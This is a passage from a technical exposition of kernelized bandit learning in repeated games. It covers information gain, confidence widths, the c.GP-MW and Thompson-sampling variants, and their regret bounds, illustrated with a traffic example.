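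For a worked example, let $x$ be the traffic on one road, in hundreds of cars above the usual level, and ignore everything else. Take $k(x,x') = \exp(-(x-x')^2/2)$ and $\lambda = 1$. The player drives once in usual traffic, $x=0$, and observes a reward of 0.8. At $x = 0$ the estimate is $0.8/(1+1) = 0.4$, because the regularisation acts like one earlier observation of zero. At $x=1$ the similarity to the data is $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$, so

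$$\mu(1) = \frac{0.61 \times 0.8}{2} \approx 0.24, \qquad \sigma(1) = \sqrt{1 - \frac{0.61^2}{2}} \approx 0.90.$$

If the player keeps driving at $x=0$ and the rewards average 0.8, the numbers develop as follows.

| Observations at $x=0$ | Estimate at 0 | Uncertainty at 0 | Estimate at 1 | Uncertainty at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
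| 100 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

A hundred repeats leave little uncertainty at $x=0$, but the uncertainty at $x=1$ can never fall below $\sqrt{1-e^{-1}} \approx 0.795$ however often the player drives in usual traffic. One trip at $x=1$ after the hundred would reduce it to 0.62. With $\beta = 2$, the upper confidence bound at $x=1$ is still at its ceiling of 1 after the repeats, so the player keeps treating heavier traffic as possibly excellent until it has evidence from there.

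### Information gain

The information gain is

$$\gamma_T = \max_{x_1,\dots,x_T} \tfrac12 \log\det\big(\mathbf{I} + \mathbf{K}_T/\lambda\big),$$

the most that $T$ noisy observations could reveal about the function if the player could place them anywhere. With $\lambda=1$, a hundred observations at a single point have a value of $\frac12\ln 101 \approx 2.3$. A hundred observations at points that the kernel treats as unrelated have a value of $50 \ln 2 \approx 35$, because each of them is news. A small $\gamma_T$ means that the function soon runs out of surprises.

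This can be made exact. The log determinant splits into one term per round,

$$\tfrac12\log\det(\mathbf{I}+\mathbf{K}_T/\lambda) = \tfrac12\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)}{\lambda}\Big),$$

so each observation contributes according to how uncertain the player was just before making it. If $k(x,x)\le 1$, no squared uncertainty exceeds 1, and because the logarithm is concave, each term is at least $\frac12\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)\ln(1+1/\lambda)$. Hence

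$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t) \le \frac{2\gamma_T}{\ln(1+1/\lambda)},\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_{t-1}(x_t) \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,T\gamma_T}{\ln(1+1/\lambda)}}.$$

In the example with a hundred repeats, the squared uncertainties are $1, \frac12, \dots, \frac1{100}$. They add up to 5.2, and the formula gives an upper bound of 6.7 for those observations.

The inequality is useful in a game because it holds for every sequence of combinations. Opponents can steer play towards situations the player has never met, but each visit reduces the uncertainty nearby, and the total uncertainty is bounded. With $\gamma_T = 50$ and $\lambda = 1$, the average uncertainty over 10,000 rounds is at most 0.12.

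### How wide the confidence bound has to be

For the upper confidence bound to deserve its name, $\beta_t$ must be large enough. The standard choice is

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_t + \ln(1/\delta)\big)},$$

where $R$ is the noise level (the standard deviation, if the noise is normal). With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true reward then lies within $\beta_t\sigma_t(x)$ of $\mu_t(x)$ for all combinations and all rounds at once. The term $B$ covers the error that comes from pulling the estimate towards zero, and the other term covers the noise. A lemma in the appendix of the 2020 paper by Sessa and colleagues divides both terms by a further $\sqrt\lambda$, which makes the interval too narrow when $\lambda > 1$. The two versions agree at $\lambda = 1$.

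Suppose $B = R = \lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Then $\beta$ is 6.1 when the information gain is 10 and 11.3 when it is 50. A player can get a somewhat smaller $\beta$ by replacing $2\gamma_t$ with $\log\det(\mathbf{I}+\mathbf{K}_t/\lambda)$, which is never larger and is computed from the combinations that actually came up.

The upper confidence bound exceeds the true reward by at most $2\beta_t\sigma_t$ at the combination played. These errors sum to at most $4\beta_T\sqrt{\lambda T\gamma_T}$ over the game when $\lambda \ge 1$. Since $\beta_T$ grows like $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$, this bound is of order $\gamma_T\sqrt T$, which is the learning term in the regret of GP-MW and c.GP-MW.

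### How fast the information gain grows

| Kernel | Growth of $\gamma_T$ | Is $\gamma_T\sqrt T$ sublinear? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $d\log T$ | Yes |
| Squared exponential | $(\log T)^{d+1}$ | Yes |
| Matérn with smoothness $\nu$ | $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$, times a power of $\log T$ | Only if $\nu > d/2$ |

The 2020 paper by Sessa and colleagues swaps the first two rates, which makes the squared exponential kernel seem to cause no problems in high dimensions. The 2019 paper gives the correct rate for that kernel.

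For the Matérn kernel, the bound $\gamma_T\sqrt T$ is sublinear when $\gamma_T$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$, which requires $d/(2\nu+d) < 1/2$, or $\nu > d/2$. Srinivas, Krause and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, introduced the information gain to the study of bandits, but their exponent of $d(d+1)/(2\nu+d(d+1))$ requires the stricter condition $\nu > d(d+1)/2$. With $\nu = 2.5$, their condition allows only one input, whereas the exponent in the table allows four. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, obtained the better exponent from the rate at which the kernel's eigenvalues decay. Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, have since found upper and lower bounds on the information gain for the Matérn and squared exponential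 kernels that match up to constant factors, so these rates cannot be improved.

Choosing $\lambda$ differently can still improve the regret bound. Many analyses treat $\lambda$ as a small constant, but Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, let it grow with the number of rounds, at a rate that depends on the smoothness of the kernel. In GP-UCB, a single learner facing a fixed function always takes the action with the highest upper confidence bound. Their regret bound for the Matérn kernel is of order $T^{(\nu+2d)/(2\nu+2d)}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is sublinear for every $\nu$ they consider.

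The same trick should work for c.GP-MW. Its guarantee allows any $\lambda \ge 1$, and its learning term $4\beta_T\sqrt{\lambda T\gamma_T}$ has two parts, one of order $B\sqrt{\lambda T\gamma_T}$ and one of order $R\gamma_T\sqrt T$. Raising $\lambda$ lowers $\gamma_T$, which shrinks the noise part and inflates the part with $B$. The two balance at about $\lambda = T^{d/(2\nu+2d)}$, and the result is the exponent that Whitehouse and colleagues found. For $\nu = 2.5$:

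| Number of inputs $d$ | Exponent of $T$, constant $\lambda$ | Exponent of $T$, growing $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

So c.GP-MW keeps a guarantee with rough payoff functions, though the one for kernelized Exp3, 0.58 per context, remains better.

### Can the confidence bound be tighter?

The width $\beta_T$ contributes a factor of $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ to the regret, and for years it was unclear whether the width had to be that large. If the player fixes all its observation points in advance, a width that grows only logarithmically is enough for suitable kernels. The difficulty arises when the player chooses points based on earlier rewards, because its choices then depend on earlier noise and the errors may not cancel.

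Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, showed that the large width is unavoidable in general. Their example uses the sum of a linear kernel on one input and a periodic kernel on another. The sampling rule sets the linear input from past noise so that errors accumulate in the slope estimate. After $n$ observations, with probability at least 6/11, the error at a point fixed beforehand is of order $B + (R/\sqrt\lambda)\sqrt{\gamma_n}$ times the stated uncertainty. Computing the width from the data does not avoid the problem in this example. Whether the Matérn or the squared exponential kernel alone can lead to errors this large remains open.

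A single learner can avoid this problem by collecting data in batches or stages, which limits the dependence between points and noise and gives regret of order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$. Ma and Scarlett (2026), in *A General $\widetilde{\Omega}(\sqrt{T \gamma_T})$ Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits*, proved that this rate is the best possible up to logarithms for a broad class of kernels. In a game, the other players determine part of each data point, so a player cannot plan batches in the same way. An opponent who could see the player's noisy rewards might even choose actions using something like Hu and Simchi-Levi's sampling rule.

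### Choosing a kernel

A player encodes most of what it knows about its game in the kernel. A product of kernels treats two combinations as similar only if they are similar in every part, and it lets the player measure similarity differently for each part. Sessa and colleagues (2019) recommend movies to users whose identity is unknown until afterwards. They multiply a linear kernel on 15 features of each movie by a kernel that treats all 943 users as unrelated. A rating from one user then gives no information about another user's taste, and the player has to learn $943\times15 = 14{,}145$ numbers.

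Their kernel for drivers makes better use of structure. It multiplies a linear kernel on routes, which makes two routes more similar the more roads they share, by a polynomial kernel on the traffic on those roads, including the player's own. A polynomial fits because, in the traffic model they use, the time to drive along a road is $c\,(1+0.15\,(v/C)^4)$ for traffic $v$, capacity $C$ and empty-road time $c$. When capacity became the context in 2020, they divided traffic by capacity before applying the polynomial. The polynomial then gets the same input from 500 cars on a road with capacity 1,000 as from 1,000 cars on a road with capacity 2,000, so the player can predict rewards for capacities it has never seen.

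A sum of kernels suits payoffs that are themselves sums. Its information gain is at most the sum of the separate kernels' gains, and *CSI-Free Positioning of Movable Antennas for IoT Networks* (2026) uses this bound to place $M$ antennas. With a squared exponential kernel on all the positions together, the information gain after $n$ measurements is of order $(\log n)^{M+1}$. With a sum of kernels on single antennas and pairs, it is of order $M^2(\log n)^3$, but this introduces some error because the true function is not exactly such a sum.

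Travel time along a route is exactly the sum of the travel times on its roads. If a driver's possible routes cover 15 roads, a general polynomial of degree four in all 15 traffic levels has 3,876 coefficients, while one polynomial of degree four per road gives 75 in total. A kernel that adds one term for each road that two routes share would leave only those 75 to estimate.

### Many players

Every additional player whose action matters separately adds at least one input. This underlies the objection in the NeurIPS reviews that $\gamma_T$ might outweigh the saving from replacing $K$ with $\log K$. In their published reply, Sessa and colleagues concede that $\gamma_T$ can dominate the regret bound. They add that for most widely used kernels $\gamma_T$ depends on the dimension $d$ and not on $K$, and that $d$ grows only linearly with the number of players.

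This is true but less reassuring than it sounds, because for the squared exponential kernel $d$ is in the exponent. Ignoring constants, the bound on average regret drops below 1 when $(\log T)^{d+1}$ falls below $\sqrt T$, which takes about 24 million rounds with two inputs and about $10^{20}$ with five. For a linear kernel, $\gamma_T$ grows only linearly with the number of players, so the reply is a good one in that case.

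Independence from $K$ also requires the actions to be points in a space of fixed dimension, such as prices on a scale, where adding more prices in between adds little to learn. If the actions are 500 unrelated products, $\gamma_T$ grows with their number and the advantage over Exp3 largely disappears. In NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020), the chair asked for a clearer account of how $\gamma_T$ depends on such basic quantities.

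The solution is to describe the other players with fewer numbers. When the payoff depends only on totals, the totals are enough. *Mean-Field Bayesian Optimisation* by Steinberg, Ziomek and colleagues (2025) uses a more general method, in which the kernel takes as input the share of players choosing each action and ignores who chose what. If 1,000 taxis choose among ten districts, each described by two coordinates, a list of everyone's choices has 2,000 numbers, while one taxi's own choice plus the ten shares has 12, regardless of the fleet's size. Several contexts raise the number, since the method keeps separate shares for each.

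Their regret bound doesn't apply to the games here, because it assumes identical taxis that cooperate and follow a central controller. If only the shares affect the reward, their kernel can still be used, since c.GP-MW accepts any kernel. But twelve inputs are still far too many for a useful guarantee with a squared exponential kernel. If a driver's reward depends only on how many others chose the same district, that count is the only input needed about the other drivers.

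### When the kernel is wrong

The theory assumes that the player knows the right kernel, and Iwazaki leaves unknown kernels to future work. The dangerous mistake is to assume too much smoothness. In the road example with 100 observations averaging 0.8 at $x=0$, a player who sets the length scale to 10 instead of 1 estimates the reward at $x=1$ as 0.79 with an uncertainty of 0.14. With $\beta=2$, the interval starts at 0.51. If the true reward in heavier traffic is 0.2, the interval misses it by a wide margin. The kernel does allow such a drop, but only for functions with a norm of at least 6, and a player who had set $B=6$ would have had an interval wide enough to include 0.2.

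Sometimes no function with a reasonable norm fits the payoffs exactly, and the best one is off by up to $\varepsilon$ at some combinations of actions and context. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) gives the usual penalty for a single learner as $\sqrt{\gamma_n}\,n\varepsilon$ over $n$ rounds. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma_n = 50$, that is 0.07 per round, seven times the model's error. The paper reduces the penalty to order $n\varepsilon$ by modifying an algorithm that splits the domain into smaller pieces. Nobody appears to have done the same for c.GP-MW, so a player should expect the larger penalty.

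### Computing the estimate

The matrix $\mathbf{K}_t$ gains a row and a column every round. Solving the equations from scratch takes on the order of $t^3$ steps, and updating the previous solution takes about $t^2$. A laptop can hold the 100 million entries the matrix has after 10,000 rounds, but not the trillion it has after a million.

A player can avoid this in several ways. If the same combinations keep coming up, the player can store one average reward and a count for each, so the matrix in the game with two roads and two kinds of weather is never larger than $8\times8$. Linear and polynomial kernels have finitely many coefficients, which a player can update directly with an amount of computation that does not grow over time. For other kernels, the Nyström approximation represents all the data through a small set of well-chosen points. Iwazaki uses it to reduce the computation per round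 of kernelized Exp3 from order $K^3$ to order $K\gamma_T^2+\gamma_T^3$, up to logarithms. With 5,000 actions and $\gamma_T = 50$, this reduces the computation by a factor of about 10,000.

### The width in practice

In their traffic experiments, Sessa and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 2 instead of using the formula, because they found the theoretical values much too cautious. How risky this is depends mostly on the noise. With $B = \lambda = 1$, $\gamma_t = 50$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives 11.3 for a noise level of 1 but 2.03 for a noise level of 0.1. If the payoff function were a draw from the Gaussian process, with normal noise of variance $\lambda$, the true reward at any one combination would lie below $\mu+2\sigma$ with a probability of about 98%. This guarantee is weaker than the theorem's, which covers all combinations and rounds together, and the regret bound does not apply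 to a player who relies on the weaker one.

If the bound on an action's payoff is too high, the player takes the action more often, sees lower rewards than expected and corrects the estimate. But if the bound is too low, the action's weight shrinks and the player rarely takes it again, so the error can last for the rest of the game.

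## Choosing actions when contexts are few

A player who meets only a few contexts can keep a separate set of weights for each one and still learn a single payoff function from all rounds. Sessa and colleagues give this version of c.GP-MW in the appendix to their 2020 paper, with a regret bound that holds with high probability whatever the other players do.

### One round of c.GP-MW

The player keeps a running total $S(a,z)$ for each action $a$ and context $z$, starting at zero. In round $t$:

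1. It sees the context $z_t$ and counts how many rounds have had this context, including the current one. Call the count $n$.
2. It sets the learning rate $\eta = 2\sqrt{\ln K / n}$.
3. It draws its action at random, taking action $a$ with probability
$$p_t(a) = \frac{\exp\big(\eta\, S(a,z_t)\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(\eta\, S(b,z_t)\big)}.$$
4. It receives a noisy reward and sees the others' actions $a_t^{-i}$.
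5. For each of its $K$ actions it computes the upper confidence bound
$$u_t(a) = \min\{\mu_{t-1}(x) + \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x),\ 1\}, \qquad x = (a, a_t^{-i}, z_t),$$
and adds $u_t(a)$ to $S(a,z_t)$. The totals for all other contexts stay as they are.
6. It adds the new reward to its data and updates its estimate of the payoff function.

The player uses the bound $u_t(a)$ instead of the observed reward, even for the action it took. It uses the observed reward only in the kernel regression, where the reward can improve later estimates for every context.

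In the road example, suppose that the driver has some records of earlier trips, so its estimates do not start from nothing. On two clear mornings the other driver took road S, and the true rewards were 0.9 on M and 0.5 on S. The driver's upper confidence bounds were 0.95 and 0.92 for M, and 0.70 and 0.60 for S, which makes totals of 1.87 and 1.30. On the third clear morning $n = 3$ and $\eta = 2\sqrt{\ln 2/3} \approx 0.96$, so the driver takes M with probability

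$$\frac{e^{0.96\times1.87}}{e^{0.96\times1.87}+e^{0.96\times1.30}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.96\times0.57}} \approx 0.63.$$

Suppose the driver takes M and the other driver does too. The true reward is 0.4, and the driver observes 0.43. The driver has little experience of sharing M in clear weather, so its bounds for this morning are loose, perhaps 0.80 for M and 0.85 for S. The clear-weather totals rise to 2.67 for M and 2.15 for S. On the next clear morning, the learning rate is 0.83 and the probability of choosing M is 0.61. The snow totals do not change.

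### Why the regret stays small

Sessa and colleagues set $\beta_t$ by the standard formula, with $\delta/2$ in place of $\delta$ and $\gamma_{t-1}$ in place of $\gamma_t$. If $\lambda \ge 1$, the contextual regret then satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_c(T) \le \sqrt{T|\mathcal{Z}|\ln K} + \sqrt{\tfrac12 T\ln(2/\delta)} + 4\beta_T\sqrt{\lambda T\gamma_T}.$$

The proof has four steps. Let $\pi^\star$ be the best policy in hindsight and $x_t$ the combination of actions and context in round $t$.

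The first step is to bound the best policy's reward optimistically. With probability at least $1-\delta/2$, the true payoff lies within $\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x)$ of $\mu_{t-1}(x)$ for every combination $x$ and every round $t$. The best policy's reward in round $t$ is then at most $u_t(\pi^\star(z_t))$.

The second step is the cost of uncertainty. The reward of the action the player took may be lower than $u_t(a_t)$, but by no more than $2\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$. Therefore

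$$R_c(T) \le \sum_{t=1}^T \big[u_t(\pi^\star(z_t)) - u_t(a_t)\big] + 2\beta_T\sum_{t=1}^T \sigma_{t-1}(x_t).$$

For $\lambda \ge 1$, the bound on summed uncertainty implies that the last sum is at most $2\sqrt{\lambda T\gamma_T}$, which gives the third term of the theorem. The sum includes uncertainty only at combinations that came up, so poor knowledge of an action the player never takes adds nothing to it.

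Because the player draws $a_t$ at random, $u_t(a_t)$ can differ from its average $\bar u_t = \sum_a p_t(a)u_t(a)$. Given the past, each difference has mean zero and a range of at most 1, so by the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality, their sum over $T$ rounds exceeds $\sqrt{\frac12 T\ln(2/\delta)}$ with probability at most $\delta/2$.

This step works only if $u_t$ does not depend on the draw, so the player computes $u_t$ before adding the new reward to its data. The 2020 paper writes the bound as if it already included that reward, which would invalidate the argument. Sessa and colleagues' 2019 proof for GP-MW avoids this problem because it uses only earlier rounds.

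What remains is the sum of $u_t(\pi^\star(z_t)) - \bar u_t$, which is the regret of multiplicative weights with the numbers $u_t(a)$ as rewards. A policy takes the same action whenever a context recurs, so the sum splits by context. With a decreasing learning rate, the regret of multiplicative weights is at most $\ln K$ divided by the last rate, plus an eighth of the sum of all the rates. For a context that appears $T_z$ times, this is

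$$\tfrac12\sqrt{T_z\ln K} + \tfrac14\sqrt{\ln K}\sum_{n=1}^{T_z}\frac{1}{\sqrt n} \le \sqrt{T_z\ln K}.$$

A player who knew $T_z$ in advance could have had $\sqrt{T_z\ln K/2}$, so not knowing it costs a factor of $\sqrt2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\sum_z\sqrt{T_z\ln K} \le \sqrt{|\mathcal{Z}|\sum_z T_z\ln K} = \sqrt{T|\mathcal{Z}|\ln K},$$

which completes the proof.

### How large the bound is

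With 10,000 rounds, 100 actions, five contexts, $\gamma_T = 10$, $\lambda = B = 1$, a noise level of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.05$, we get $\beta_T \approx 1.52$.

| Source of regret | Term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | $\sqrt{T\lvert\mathcal{Z}\rvert\ln K}$ | 480 |
| Random sampling | $\sqrt{\frac12 T\ln(2/\delta)}$ | 136 |
| Learning the payoffs | $4\beta_T\sqrt{\lambda T\gamma_T}$ | 1,927 |
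| Total | | 2,543 |

The total is about 0.25 per round, and three quarters of it comes from learning the payoff function. With $\gamma_T$ held at 10, the weights term would exceed the learning term only beyond about 80 contexts. Less noise would not help much, because $B$ alone accounts for 1,265 of the 1,927 in the learning term. The weights term is also larger than it needs to be when some contexts are rare. If one context occurs in 96% of rounds and the other four in 1% each, summing $\sqrt{T_z \ln K}$ directly gives 296 instead of 480.

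For the same game, the S-Exp3 rate $\sqrt{T|\mathcal{Z}|K\ln K}$ is about 4,800. This is only roughly comparable with the c.GP-MW figure because the constants differ. The S-Exp3 bound has an extra factor of $\sqrt2$, which makes it about 6,800. It applies to expected regret, while the c.GP-MW bound holds with 95% probability. With 10,000 actions and the same information gain, the weights term for c.GP-MW rises to only 679, while the S-Exp3 rate reaches nearly 68,000, far more than the number of rounds.

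Constants also change the comparison with kernelized Exp3, which has a better rate than c.GP-MW in games without contexts. With $B = \lambda = 1$ and the best learning rate, Iwazaki's theorem bounds its regret by about $8\sqrt{T\gamma_T\ln K}+4\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$. If the information gain over the player's own actions is 5, this bound is about 4,700 for one context and 10,000 rounds, compared with about 2,300 for c.GP-MW. With five equally common contexts it is about 10,600, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the number of rounds. Better constants may be possible, but c.GP-MW has the better published guarantee at this size.

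### Why the player must randomise

A player that learns the payoffs perfectly can still have large regret if its choices are predictable, as in matching pennies. This also happens in a milder game where the player earns 1 for matching the opponent's choice between two options and $1-\Delta$ otherwise. A predictable player's regret in this game can grow by at least $\Delta/2$ per round.

Sessa and colleagues (2019) point out that GP-UCB and StableOpt cannot guarantee vanishing regret against an opponent who adapts, because both are deterministic once the past is known. StableOpt takes the action with the highest upper confidence bound under the least favorable move by the opponent. In the paper's movie-recommendation test, neither method's average regret went to zero.

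Randomising protects the player because everyone acts at the same time. In c.GP-MW the opponent may know the player's probabilities and whole history, but not the result of the current draw. An opponent who saw the draw before moving could hold the player to $1-\Delta$ in the matching game, however the player randomised.

### Other ways to choose

c.GP-MW has two interchangeable parts, an estimate of the missing rewards and a rule for turning totals into probabilities. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games*, vary both. They study games without contexts, but a player can run a separate copy of their update rule for each context, as c.GP-MW does with weights.

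Regret matching is an alternative to multiplicative weights that has no learning rate to set. For each action, the player adds up how much more that action would have earned than the player's own mixture did. If any sums are positive, the player chooses among the actions with positive sums, with probability proportional to each sum. Otherwise, the player can choose in any way.

On the road example, regret matching reacts much more sharply than multiplicative weights. The driver starts by choosing M and S with equal probability, and the bounds on the first clear morning are 0.95 for M and 0.70 for S, an average of 0.825. The sums are $+0.125$ for M and $-0.125$ for S, so the driver takes M with certainty on the second clear morning. The driver does the same on the third, when multiplicative weights would give M a probability of 0.63.

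The regret rates with a single context are as follows. In the last row, Li and colleagues assume that the payoff function is a random draw from the Gaussian process.

| Estimate of the missing rewards | Multiplicative weights | Regret matching |
|---|---|---|
| The true rewards | $\sqrt{T\log K}$ | $\sqrt{TK}$ |
| Importance weighting | $\sqrt{TK\log K}$ | $T^{2/3}K^{2/3}$ |
| Upper confidence bounds or optimistic sampling | $\sqrt{T\log K}+\sqrt{\gamma_T T\log(KT)}$ | $\sqrt{TK}+\sqrt{\gamma_T T\log(KT)}$ |

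With 10,000 rounds, 100 actions and five contexts, the worst-case regret bound for running a separate copy of regret matching in each context has a term of order $\sqrt{T|\mathcal{Z}|K} \approx 2{,}200$. The corresponding term for multiplicative weights is about 480. Regret matching still learned faster in most of Li and colleagues' simulations, so the worst-case rates are a poor guide to which rule is faster in practice.

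### Where plain Thompson sampling fails

Thompson sampling replaces the upper confidence bound with a random draw. For each action, the player draws a reward from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_t(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t(x)$ and caps it at 1. This works well for a single learner facing a fixed function, but Li and colleagues show that it can fail in a game when combined with regret matching.

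Their example is the matching game, with an opponent who knows the payoffs and the player's probabilities and always plays the best reply. The player has two actions and starts with even probabilities, and regret matching makes it choose one of them with certainty in the second round. If it chooses the second action, the opponent replies with the first. The player then earns $1-\Delta$ in every round it keeps to that choice, while its first action would have earned 1.

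The player has never tried its first action against this reply, so its estimate there is still the prior, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its estimate for the second action, which is the wrong one, approaches $1-\Delta$. The second action therefore appears to gain about $1-\Delta$ on the first in each round, while the random errors in the running sum over $t$ rounds grow only like $\sqrt t$. With $\Delta = 0.1$ and a noise variance of 0.1, the apparent lead after ten rounds is about 8.8 with a standard deviation of 3.2, so the sum favors the first action with probability about 0.3%.

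For these values, Li and colleagues calculate a probability of at least 0.54 that the player keeps playing its second-round action forever. Whichever action that is, the opponent mismatches it in every later round and the player loses 0.1 per round. The expected regret is therefore at least about 0.054 per round, or 540 after 10,000 rounds. A player using multiplicative weights with full information would have regret of at most 59.

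The proof covers only regret matching, but multiplicative weights with the decreasing rates of c.GP-MW can fail in the same way. The apparent deficit of the untried action grows in proportion to $n$ and the learning rate falls like $1/\sqrt n$, so the probability of trying the action falls roughly like $e^{-c\sqrt n}$ for some constant $c$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so there is a positive chance that the player never tries the action again.

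With upper confidence bounds, the player eventually switches to the untried action. That action's bound stays at 1 as long as $\beta_t \ge 1$, while the bound for the other action falls towards 0.9. The untried action's total therefore catches up by nearly 0.1 per round until the player switches.

The failure depends partly on a prior mean of 0, which is below every payoff in this game. Kernel ridge regression also pulls its estimates towards zero, so a player who dropped the bonus from c.GP-MW would run the same risk. Li and colleagues conjecture that the failure persists even with the correct prior, but do not prove it.

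Thompson sampling is sound in a different setting, where one learner controls both sides of a zero-sum game (Abe, Ariu and Wang, 2026, *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*). The learner first tries every pair of actions once. In every later round it draws a complete payoff matrix from its posterior and plays a Nash equilibrium of that matrix.

Abe and colleagues measure the duality gap, which is how much the two sides together could gain by switching to their best replies. If the true game has a unique equilibrium, the expected total gap grows like $\sqrt T$, or like $\log T$ if neither side mixes at equilibrium. They also find the exact constant for the $\sqrt T$ term. For the matching game with a noise variance of 0.1, it is about 1.43, which implies a total gap of about 143 after 10,000 rounds if the limit is already accurate by then. The learner controls both sides, so no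 opponent can steer it away from the information it needs. A player who controls only one side may be kept from that information. Abe and colleagues cite earlier work by O'Donoghue and others in which an opponent prevents learning and Thompson sampling has linear regret.

### Optimistic sampling

Li and colleagues fix the method by drawing $M$ samples for each action instead of one, keeping the largest and clipping it to between 0 and 1. In the matching game with $\Delta = 0.1$, the probability that the untried action's sample exceeds 0.9 rises from 18% with a single draw to 87% with the largest of ten, so the action looks good often enough for the player to choose it.

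The sampled reward does not have to be optimistic in every round. If it falls below the true reward with a probability of order $1/\sqrt t$ in round $t$, and each such failure adds at most 1 to the regret, the failures add at most order $\sqrt T$ to the expected regret, because $\sum_{t\le T} 1/\sqrt t \le 2\sqrt T$.

Guaranteeing this takes a very large number of samples, $M$. The formula in Li and colleagues' proof gives $M \approx 520{,}000$ for 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, but in their experiments they used 10, 20 or 30 and found little difference. The largest of 30 normal draws is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so with 30 samples the method resembles an upper confidence bound with some random variation and $\beta_t$ near 2, the value that Sessa and colleagues chose in their traffic experiments. Computation need not limit $M$, because the largest of $M$ standard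 normal draws has the same distribution as $\Phi^{-1}(U^{1/M})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $U$ is one uniform random number between 0 and 1.

### The Bayesian analysis

The learning term in Li and colleagues' bound is of order $\sqrt{\gamma_T T\log(KT)}$, compared with $\gamma_T\sqrt T$ for c.GP-MW. Ignoring logarithms, it is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$. This improvement comes from the assumptions, so it applies to upper confidence bounds as well as to optimistic sampling.

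Sessa and colleagues treat the payoff function as fixed and unknown. Their interval has to remain valid when the player's choices depend on earlier noise, which is why $\beta_T$ contains $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$. Li and colleagues assume that the payoff function is drawn at random from the Gaussian process and that the noise is normal with known variance. Given the history, the payoff at any combination then follows exactly the normal distribution that the regression gives, however the player chose its data. The interval only needs to cover the player's $K$ actions against the opponent's actual move, and a width of $\sqrt{2\ln(K\sqrt t)}$ is enough.

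| Information gain | Width for a fixed function | Width for a random function |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 11.4 | 4.3 |

These widths are for 100 actions in round 10,000, with $B = R = \lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The advantage can disappear when the noise level $R$ is small, because the width for a fixed function is then close to $B$.

Li and colleagues prove a bound on regret averaged over payoff functions drawn from the prior, although they state their theorem as if it held for each function. Regret on a particular function can be higher than this average. The bound is also on expected regret, so it does not limit the chance of an unusually bad run.

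The proof also requires the opponent's move to be independent of the player's payoff function, given the history of play. This condition fails if the opponent knows something about the player's payoffs that the player does not yet know, because the opponent's moves are then evidence about the payoffs and the normal distribution from the regression is no longer correct. For example, a rival firm may know the market better than the player, and the opponent in the matching game knows the payoffs exactly. The same problem arises if whoever picks the contexts knows more than the player. The $\gamma_T\sqrt T$ bound for c.GP-MW holds in all these cases.

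## Choosing actions when contexts are many or never repeat

Keeping separate weights for each context stops working when there are many contexts. With 10,000 rounds and 100 actions, the weights term $\sqrt{T|\mathcal{Z}|\ln K}$ is 480 for five contexts and about 6,800 for 1,000. Beyond about 2,200 contexts it exceeds the number of rounds. If the context is the exact temperature and snow depth, no context repeats. The player then starts a new set of weights every morning and always chooses at random, even if it knows the payoff function well.

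The player lacks a record of how the others behave in the current context, but can still estimate payoffs there because the kernel carries evidence from one context to another. Sessa and colleagues' 2020 paper gives two ways to make up for the missing record. The ball rule assumes that similar contexts call for similar actions, and the reuse rule assumes that the others' actions are unrelated to the current context.

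### Grouping similar contexts

Suppose each context is a list of $c$ numbers between 0 and 1. Under the ball rule, the player groups contexts as they arrive.

1. It sees $z_t$ and finds the nearest of the centres it has stored, where the distance is the sum of the differences in each coordinate.
2. If that centre is more than $\varepsilon$ away, $z_t$ becomes a new centre with its own set of equal weights.
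3. Otherwise the player draws its action using the nearest centre's weights, and updates only those weights after the round.

The upper confidence bounds still use the actual context $z_t$. The idea of covering the contexts with balls comes from *Online Learning with Prior Knowledge*, a 2007 paper by Hazan and Megiddo on learning with full information.

The radius $\varepsilon$ involves a trade-off. Suppose that the best policy changes its action by at most $L_p$ per unit of distance between contexts, and that the reward changes by at most $L_r$ per unit of change in the player's action. Using one action throughout a ball then costs at most $L_rL_p\varepsilon$ per round. Sessa and colleagues count at most $(1/\varepsilon)^c$ balls, each with its own weights to learn, so the regret from choosing actions is at most

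$$L_rL_pT\varepsilon + \sqrt{T\varepsilon^{-c}\ln K}.$$

Smaller balls reduce the first term and increase the second. With $\varepsilon = (L_rL_p)^{-2/(c+2)}\,T^{-1/(c+2)}$, both grow like $T^{(c+1)/(c+2)}$, and their sum is at most $2(L_rL_p)^{c/(c+2)}\,T^{(c+1)/(c+2)}\sqrt{\ln K}$. The terms for random sampling and for learning the payoffs are the same as with few contexts.

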